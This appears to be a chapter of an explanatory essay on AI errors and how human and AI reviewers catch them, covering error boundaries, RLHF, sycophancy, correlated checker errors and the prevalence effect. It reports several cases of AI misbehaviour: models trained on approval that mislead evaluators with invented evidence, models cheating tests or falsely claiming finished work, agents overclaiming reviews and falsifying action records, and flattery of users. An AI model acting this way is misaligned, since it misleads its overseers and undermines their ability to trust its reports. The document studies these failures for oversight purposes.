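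Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors are random is most defensible if it means that the errors are unrelated to what people find hard. That was true of ChatGPT's mathematics in 2023 but not of GPT-5.6 Sol's word puzzles in 2026, and the values of *κ* for recent vision models are well above 0. Schneier and Sanders were writing about the models of early 2025, and "random" was probably too strong even for those. Current models' errors partly follow the human pattern and partly follow a pattern of their own.

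The errors that don't overlap can still look random to a user who doesn't know the model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the main problem with jagged ability is the type of failure, because people's intuitions about how skill carries over between tasks come from dealing with people. The practical question is then whether users can learn the model's pattern of errors.

### Error boundaries that people can learn

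Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiment with an imaginary system called Marvin, workers made better decisions when this boundary was simple and consistent, meaning that the system always failed inside it and never outside.

Under Marvin's payoffs (4 cents for accepting good advice, −16 for accepting bad advice and 0 for overriding), a worker's earnings depend on how consistent the errors are, even when the error rate is fixed. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 10 of 100 objects. If the errors are exactly the 10 red squares, a worker who knows this overrides those and accepts the rest, earning 90 × 4 = 360 cents. If only five of the errors are among the red squares and the other five are scattered, the same policy earns 85 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 260 cents. If all ten errors are scattered without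 a pattern, the worker does best to accept everything, and earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents.

Scattered errors also make the boundary harder to discover. A worker who sees Marvin fail on a red square and later succeed on one can't tell whether the rule was wrong or the first failure was a fluke, and needs more examples. Simpler boundaries help because a worker may forget or misapply a rule with several conditions, even if Marvin's errors always fit it.

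People can learn what a tool can and can't do even when its abilities differ from a human's. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people aren't confused about when to use it. They distinguish alignment, the match between a tool's abilities and what users expected beforehand, from clarity, how certain users are about what it can do. Alignment makes clarity easier, but users can also gain clarity through experience or an obvious pattern.

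This weakens the case for Schneier and Sanders's proposal to train models towards human-like mistakes, since reviewers could plan for strange mistakes just as well if they were consistent. For example, a company could tell its staff to check anything a model has counted in a picture, which would be useful whether or not people also miscount. But such a rule may not hold for another model, since the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* succeeded on largely different items.

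Marvin was also unusually easy to learn, because the objects had few visible features and workers got immediate feedback. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for summaries works with documents that differ in many ways and may never hear about an error. Even if the chatbot's error boundary were simple, the lawyer might not learn it.

### Errors on easy tasks and reliance

If people judge AI by human standards, an error on an easy task should damage its reputation most. Older research supports this. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that automated aids lose the most trust when they fail at tasks people find easy. Anthis and colleagues cite a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) that people thought a program was less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy rather than difficult or impossible.

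Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect outside the laboratory when they showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. All the answers were useless, but some misread the question in a way a person might, while others misread it in a way a person would not. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable error, and a discussion of baby food brands would be an unreasonable one. Among parents who saw the unreasonable errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are good, so some parents probably passed up a useful tool because its mistakes seemed unreasonable.

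Anthis and colleagues tested the effect of errors on easy tasks in a preregistered experiment. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A random price decided whether they could use it, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

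More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.16). Difficulty may still matter, because the margin of uncertainty allows an effect of about three cents, roughly as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less when the tool had made five errors on easy tasks than when it had made five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

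These results conflict with earlier findings partly because the studies measured different things. Madhavan and colleagues measured trust, Papenmeier and colleagues asked for estimates of accuracy, and the bids in Anthis and colleagues' study measured reliance, which also depends on what a person has to gain. In that study, errors on easy tasks reduced people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard tasks did. The bids barely differed, which may be because people who thought less of the tool still found it worth 23 cents.

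The experiments also gave participants different evidence to learn from. The parents saw only Dewey's failures, so they had to judge it mostly by how strange each mistake was. In the diagram experiment, everybody saw the tool succeed at least half the time, and the tasks ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy. This order made the boundary between the tool's successes and failures easy to notice, even though failing on simple diagrams was unusual.

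With a clear boundary, the average bid could have hidden a change in behaviour. A participant who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. These adjustments could cancel out, leaving the average unchanged even though the participant had learned when to rely on the tool. Analysing bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether this happened.

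## Errors that training has made hard to see

Training may select for language model errors that people miss, which is a stronger claim than that these errors lack cues by accident. When an evaluator spots an error, the output gets a low rating and training makes that kind of error rarer, but an output with an overlooked error earns the same reward as a correct one. Optimisation pressure is this tendency of training to favour whatever evaluators approve, including errors they miss.

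The two claims concern different parts of the formula for residual error. Missing cues lower the share of errors that a reviewer examines (*s*), and optimisation pressure lowers the share of those examined errors that the reviewer recognises (*d*). Checking more items can raise *s* but not *d*.

### Fewer errors, but as many missed

Suppose reviewers read every output and catch 90% of obvious errors but only 10% of subtle ones. Training removes most of a system's obvious errors and doubles its subtle ones:

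| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| After training | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1 + 18 = 19 |

The system makes 70% fewer errors, but one more of them survives. Reviewers caught 82% of the errors before training and catch 37% afterwards.

This result depends on the increase in subtle errors. If training had removed the same 80 obvious errors and left the 10 subtle ones, only 10 errors would survive review. Reviewers would catch a smaller share than before, but users would be better off. They would be worse off only if subtle errors rose to 19 or more. Training that removes obvious errors therefore does harm only if it also creates subtle ones, for instance by teaching a model to argue well for a wrong answer when it can't find the right one.

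### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

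The experiments used two small models of the time. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

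| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later outputs, using the full three minutes on passages and slightly more time on programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

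The model's errors were harder to spot after RLHF. Before it, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or rest on an invented quotation unrelated to the question. After RLHF, the model still invented evidence, but its arguments were more consistent and the evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some later ones passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

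A later examination of the code casts doubt on the passage results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models were never given the passage. The model in training was given so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn only to sound right. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. When they then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

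Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that many companies outside the largest laboratories also have to truncate long texts during training. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when whoever assigns the rewards can't check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in general, because a model that can earn rewards by being right gains less from being persuasive.

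Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether their model's remaining errors were more convincing. Even if they were, the gain in accuracy could outweigh the effect. If evaluators approved wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found in this setting, then out of every 100 answers they would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards.

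The programming result has held up better, though nobody appears to have repeated it. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

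A reward that checks answers exactly removes this incentive, but it doesn't ensure that a model admits its failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong*, trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward that depended only on solving it. The final versions solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share was 63%, compared with 68% for the original model, and half the versions admitted a larger share than the original did.

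How often a model admitted failure after training therefore depended largely on chance, rather than falling steadily. If one version of a model usually admits failure, a reviewer can't assume the next will, even if it is equally accurate. Feng and colleagues made the admission rate much steadier by penalising changes from the model's original behaviour on failed answers, although their small models then solved fewer puzzles.

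### Research that people cannot easily check

Optimisation pressure should matter most where evaluators are least able to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), applies the argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research and eventually help judge whether the next system is safe. Much of the work, such as deciding how well a model's score on an honesty test predicts its behaviour elsewhere, has no clear test of success.

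Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because of optimisation pressure. Human scientists also write to satisfy referees, but training on human feedback optimises for approval more directly.

They also expect "alien mistakes", which people would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test, and a human reviewer might not think to look for that. Such mistakes resemble Schneier and Sanders's "weirdness", but some strange errors are easy to see. Any reader would notice a claim that cabbages eat goats, so training on approval should remove errors like that early and leave the strange errors in places reviewers don't look.

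Finally, a future system might support its conclusions with arguments that people cannot evaluate, using unfamiliar concepts or patterns drawn from vast amounts of data. A reviewer could then read every line and still recognise none of the errors. (Bowkis and colleagues make a separate argument about errors that several pieces of AI research share.)

These are arguments, and the paper reports no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss human and AI errors in research. It does cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work when they can't succeed, but the testers caught it. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they worry that this will change as agents take on work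 that is harder to verify.

They also note that in most fields later research tends to expose errors that reviewers missed. They consider alignment an exception, because people might discover an error only after a dangerous system was in use. The argument is therefore less worrying for work whose failures show up quickly and do little damage.

### Errors that lean in one direction

A reviewer may know roughly what an AI system's training rewarded. If those rewards push errors in a particular direction, this knowledge could suggest where to look for errors, much as knowing a person's incentives can suggest where they might lie.

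Flattery is the clearest case. Researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training increases it. In their idealised account, training changes the probability of each answer according to its reward:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*β* × reward)

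Here *β* is the strength of the optimisation pressure. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model originally agrees in 40% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, the share of agreeing answers rises to 64% when *β* is 1 and 83% when it is 2. If correction scores one point higher, the share falls to 20% when *β* is 1. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, rewarding agreement would raise the share to only 2.7% when *β* is 1, so the share of flattering answers grows most where the model's original answers were divided.

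Shapira and colleagues then measured how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score, flattery increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

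An answer that agrees with a view stated in the question therefore deserves more suspicion than one that contradicts it, and the user can ask again without stating a view. Shapira and colleagues did not test how many errors this would catch.

AI agents also tend to overstate what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files that contained planted defects. In 67.9% of attempts, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

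Agents' claims to have read everything were therefore unreliable. Agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and completed only 366 reviews, so fewer than half of such claims would be true even if every agent that completed a review said so. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Admissions were a much better cue, since agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects.

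These failures are hard to see in the final report but easy to find in the action log, which shows what the agent read. They may be less common in ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand long and thorough reading.

The same problem appears in other kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on a test in which agents operated personal apps and reported when they had finished. On another test, no AI judge that tried to detect such claims reached an AUC above 0.65, even with a full description of the task.

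Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work for looking finished, but they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Even so, in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models either claimed the review was complete or did not mention that anything was missing.

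A reviewer who knows that training rewarded reports of success has reason to doubt all such reports, but that knowledge doesn't show which are false. It helps more if the reviewer also knows when an honest report would have earned less reward, as on an impossible task. Difficulty alone may not identify these cases. Bowkis and colleagues say that misleading behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false claims on easier ones, where agents declared success after very little work.

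### Systematic and random error

Errors that lean in one direction also respond differently to repeated questions. Hägele and colleagues measure how much systematic bias and random variance each contribute to a model's error:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 crates, and a model's repeated counts average 97, with a variance of 16. The average squared error is 3² + 16 = 25, of which 64% is variance. Averaging 16 independent counts would cut the variance to 1 but leave the bias of 3, so the average squared error would be 10.

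Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and bias did not change. Several models had a larger share of their error come from variance when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

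Repeating a question can reveal variance in a model's answers, but a model that leans towards the user's opinion may give the same wrong answer each time. The user has to change the question to expose this flattery.

The results provide little evidence about how common such errors are. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training rewards had no serious flaws for the tasks they used. They warn that where rewards are flawed, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. A model's errors on science questions could therefore be largely random even if the model is under strong optimisation pressure elsewhere.

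Critics also dispute what the split implies about advanced AI. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects to calling the share of error due to variance "incoherence", because a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would then be perfectly coherent. Members of the research team agreed there that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. Neither objection affects the narrower point that averaging removes variance and leaves bias.

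### Deliberate deception

None of these errors requires an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compare what an agent reported with what it did, without judging why the two differ, and Bowkis and colleagues limit their argument to systems that are not deliberately sabotaging research. A model that pursued a hidden goal would also make errors that lean in one direction, like the thief whose false counts are all too low, but a reviewer who didn't know the goal could not use that direction as a cue.

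Methods that detect deliberate deception may not detect errors that training has made convincing by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of internal activity that worked well on a model trained to write sabotaged code. It was little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own RLHF model.

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions works in both cases, provided the agent can't alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI agents, into an incident where agents expected a grader to read their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of falsified actions.

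## Errors shared by AI systems and their checkers

Companies often have one language model check another's work because this costs less than paying experts to do it. The check helps only when the second model catches errors that the first one missed. If both models tend to go wrong on the same items, the checker will approve many of the first model's errors.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of one program, which students had written independently from the same specification. They ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their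 failures had been independent. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. Then

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

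The table shows what this means for 100 errors when each checker misses 20% of them.

| *ρ* | Errors both miss | Errors the second checker adds to the first one's catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If two checkers miss the same share of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches half as many of the errors missed by the first as an equally accurate independent checker would. If they miss different shares, *p₁* and *p₂*, the share that both miss is *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)], where *ρ* is the correlation.

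### Wrong answers that models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one public set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two mistaken models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but these agreed 60% of the time. In a larger set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

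Unlike *ρ*, this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It matters when people treat agreement as confirmation, because two identical wrong answers look like a correct answer, whereas two different ones at least reveal a problem. Some of the agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives this as a common reason why models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

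Shared errors also distort the scores that models give one another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, the scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a related bias using a finer measure of similarity. They adapted error consistency (*κ*), which researchers use to compare AI errors with people's, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They kept the formula but redefined observed agreement as the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be for two unrelated models as accurate as these. If two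 models each give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39.

Nine models then judged, without an answer key, other models' written answers to difficult questions. They tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble a good judge and deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against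 41%).

Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues worry that AI checkers will become less useful just as people come to depend on them more. But fewer errors can get through even as correlation rises. If better training cuts the share of errors that each of two checkers misses from 30% to 10%, while *ρ* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share that both miss falls from 13.2% to 6.4%. That is still much higher than the 1% that both would miss if they were independent.

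More recent evidence also suggests that a checker's accuracy can matter more than which model family it comes from. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, partly by using probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker only because it came from a different family would therefore have helped little, although the share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

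Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. This test exposed from 5% to 78% of the false statements that both models in a pair accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent with each other, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

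### Why larger panels add little

Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

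effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation]

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of checkers don't fully determine how often a whole panel misses an error. Suppose three checkers examine four errors, each checker misses two, and every pair has exactly one miss in common. Two outcomes fit these figures. All three checkers may have missed the same error, and each may also have missed a different one of the other three. Or each pair may have missed a different error, so that the panel as a whole caught all four.

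Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models can all fail on the same problem more often than pairwise correlations suggest. In one test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard estimate from the correlations was 2.1%. Voting cannot correct these failures because no model gave the right answer. However, 17 is a small number, and faulty answer keys could explain some of the failures.

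A panel of models can also choose a wrong answer when one of its members has the right one. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Chen concludes that the gains from combining models come from choosing ones that fail on different questions.

### Omissions in clinical notes

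A checker can also share a blind spot with the author because of the kind of error involved. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Developers commonly use a second model, called a judge, to compare the note with the transcript.

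Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

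In ordinary use, the judge has no correct version of the note for comparison. Without one, the design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a flag was almost no indication that something was missing. It barely helped to ask the judge eight times instead of once, tell it to look for missing information, or let a program optimise its instructions. Fox and colleagues explain that the judge can compare an added fact with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to examine.

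The remedy that worked was to break the search for gaps into specific questions. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one, such as the clindamycin allergy. On a separate set of notes, one version of this method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the basic designs.

The repair is only partial. A version that carried out the steps separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in one long instruction flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both did badly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding was gone from the examination section but remained in the doctor's conclusions.

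People may not have this trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. However, the physicians had a different task, reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients.

### What AI and human reviewers each catch

Two comparisons from 2026 show how often AI and human reviewers raise the same concerns. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI models. The scientists judged 92.3% of the best referee's criticisms correct, compared with 82% to 86% of the models'. But the models' correct criticisms were more often important. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, important and well supported,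 compared with 48.2% of the best referee's.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no referee's report, and 82% of these were correct. The models were good at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the authors' code. One scientist said that reading code takes too long to do regularly. The models did worse when a judgement depended on a field's customs. One model criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, although physicists at CERN normally keep that information within the collaboration. The models also wrongly reported that papers lacked information, in one case a whole calibration procedure.

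The models' criticisms overlapped much more than the referees' did. Two criticisms of the same paper by different models made the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two referees and 5.1% for a model and a referee. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because each model could make at most five criticisms, which would favour the most prominent problems, while referees had no limit. Still, replacing one of three referees with a model would hardly reduce the variety of a panel's criticisms, whereas replacing all three would. Together the three models made only 46.3% of the referees' criticisms.

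Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project, including which commands to run and which files to leave alone. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is wise, so review is the main safeguard. The researchers classified the comments that people and AI tools had left on changes to these files:

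| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Spelling, grammar or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| A command or link will not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |

As with the clinical notes, the AI reviewers seldom noticed what was missing. People were also much more likely than the AI reviewers to ask whether a rule should exist at all.

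Yang and colleagues then gave three AI coding agents the same changes and the full project files, and counted how many of 1,912 validated human concerns each agent raised. Each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they raised only 6.9%. These figures show that AI review would be a poor replacement for human review of these files. They don't show whether people or agents catch more errors, because agents got no credit for finding problems that people had missed. Yang and colleagues also didn't test other human reviewers against the list. In the study of scientific papers, a second referee made only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms, so another person would probably have missed many of these concerns too.

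### Many studies with one flaw

Shared errors are especially hard to notice when someone combines many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each offering evidence that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading even though they look like ten independent reasons for confidence.

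Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would mislead if it were, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could check every calculation in every paper and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the mistake is counting the papers as separate evidence.

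Human scientists share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem in AI-written research because copies of one model have the same training and internal settings and can produce far more papers than people can compare. The paper argues this but does not measure how correlated the flaws in AI-written studies are. The argument is also weaker where one experiment can settle the question, since there is then little evidence to combine.

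### Blind spots that people share

A person who checks another person's work may also make the same errors. The programmers whose errors coincided in Knight and Leveson's experiment were all human, and Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as a separate source of correlated error. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, so asking a second physicist would probably not have exposed the mistake.

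The available measurements suggest that people are more independent than models, but may overstate how independent people are. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but the majority's answer counted as correct, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as the right answer. The low overlap between scientific referees is also indirect evidence, because it reflects the points they raise rather than the errors they miss.

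If people do share blind spots, an AI checker can be valuable even when it is less accurate than a person. Suppose a referee misses 20 of the 100 errors in a paper written by people. A second referee who also misses 20%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would leave 12 errors undetected. An AI checker that misses half of all errors, but independently of the first referee, would leave 10. AI checkers can read code that referees skip, which is one reason to expect some independence.

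This advantage can disappear when an AI system also wrote the paper. If training has taught that system to make errors that people overlook, and the checker has learned from similar material, the checker may do worst on the errors that the referee misses. It might catch half of all the errors in the paper but only four of the 20 that got past the referee. Testing the referee and the checker separately would not reveal this, so an organisation has to give both the same work with known errors and count the errors that neither finds.

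## How reviewers' attention changes as errors become rarer

Tests with known errors can make reviewers look better than they are in ordinary work. People tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A test needs many errors to measure that share, whereas someone reviewing a good AI system may go for days without meeting one. The worked examples so far use a fixed value for *d*, the share of examined errors that a reviewer recognises (usually 90%), whatever the error rate. If *d* falls along with the error rate, reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors, which offsets part of every gain in accuracy.

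### Searching for rare targets

The clearest measurements come from visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial version of this task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This is called the prevalence effect. Part of it can come from habit, because people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" may begin to answer too quickly.

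Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were not too faint to see.

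The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice if every second patient suddenly had cancer. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should, if anything, try harder when real patients seem to depend on them.

Some of the extra misses may result from sensible caution about raising false alarms. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although this difference could be due to chance. If both sets of rates held for 1,000 women, ten of whom had cancer, radiologists working as they did in the clinic would miss about two more cancers and send about 70 fewer healthy women for further tests. Similarly, a reviewer who has found nothing wrong all week may become more willing to approve items that look odd.

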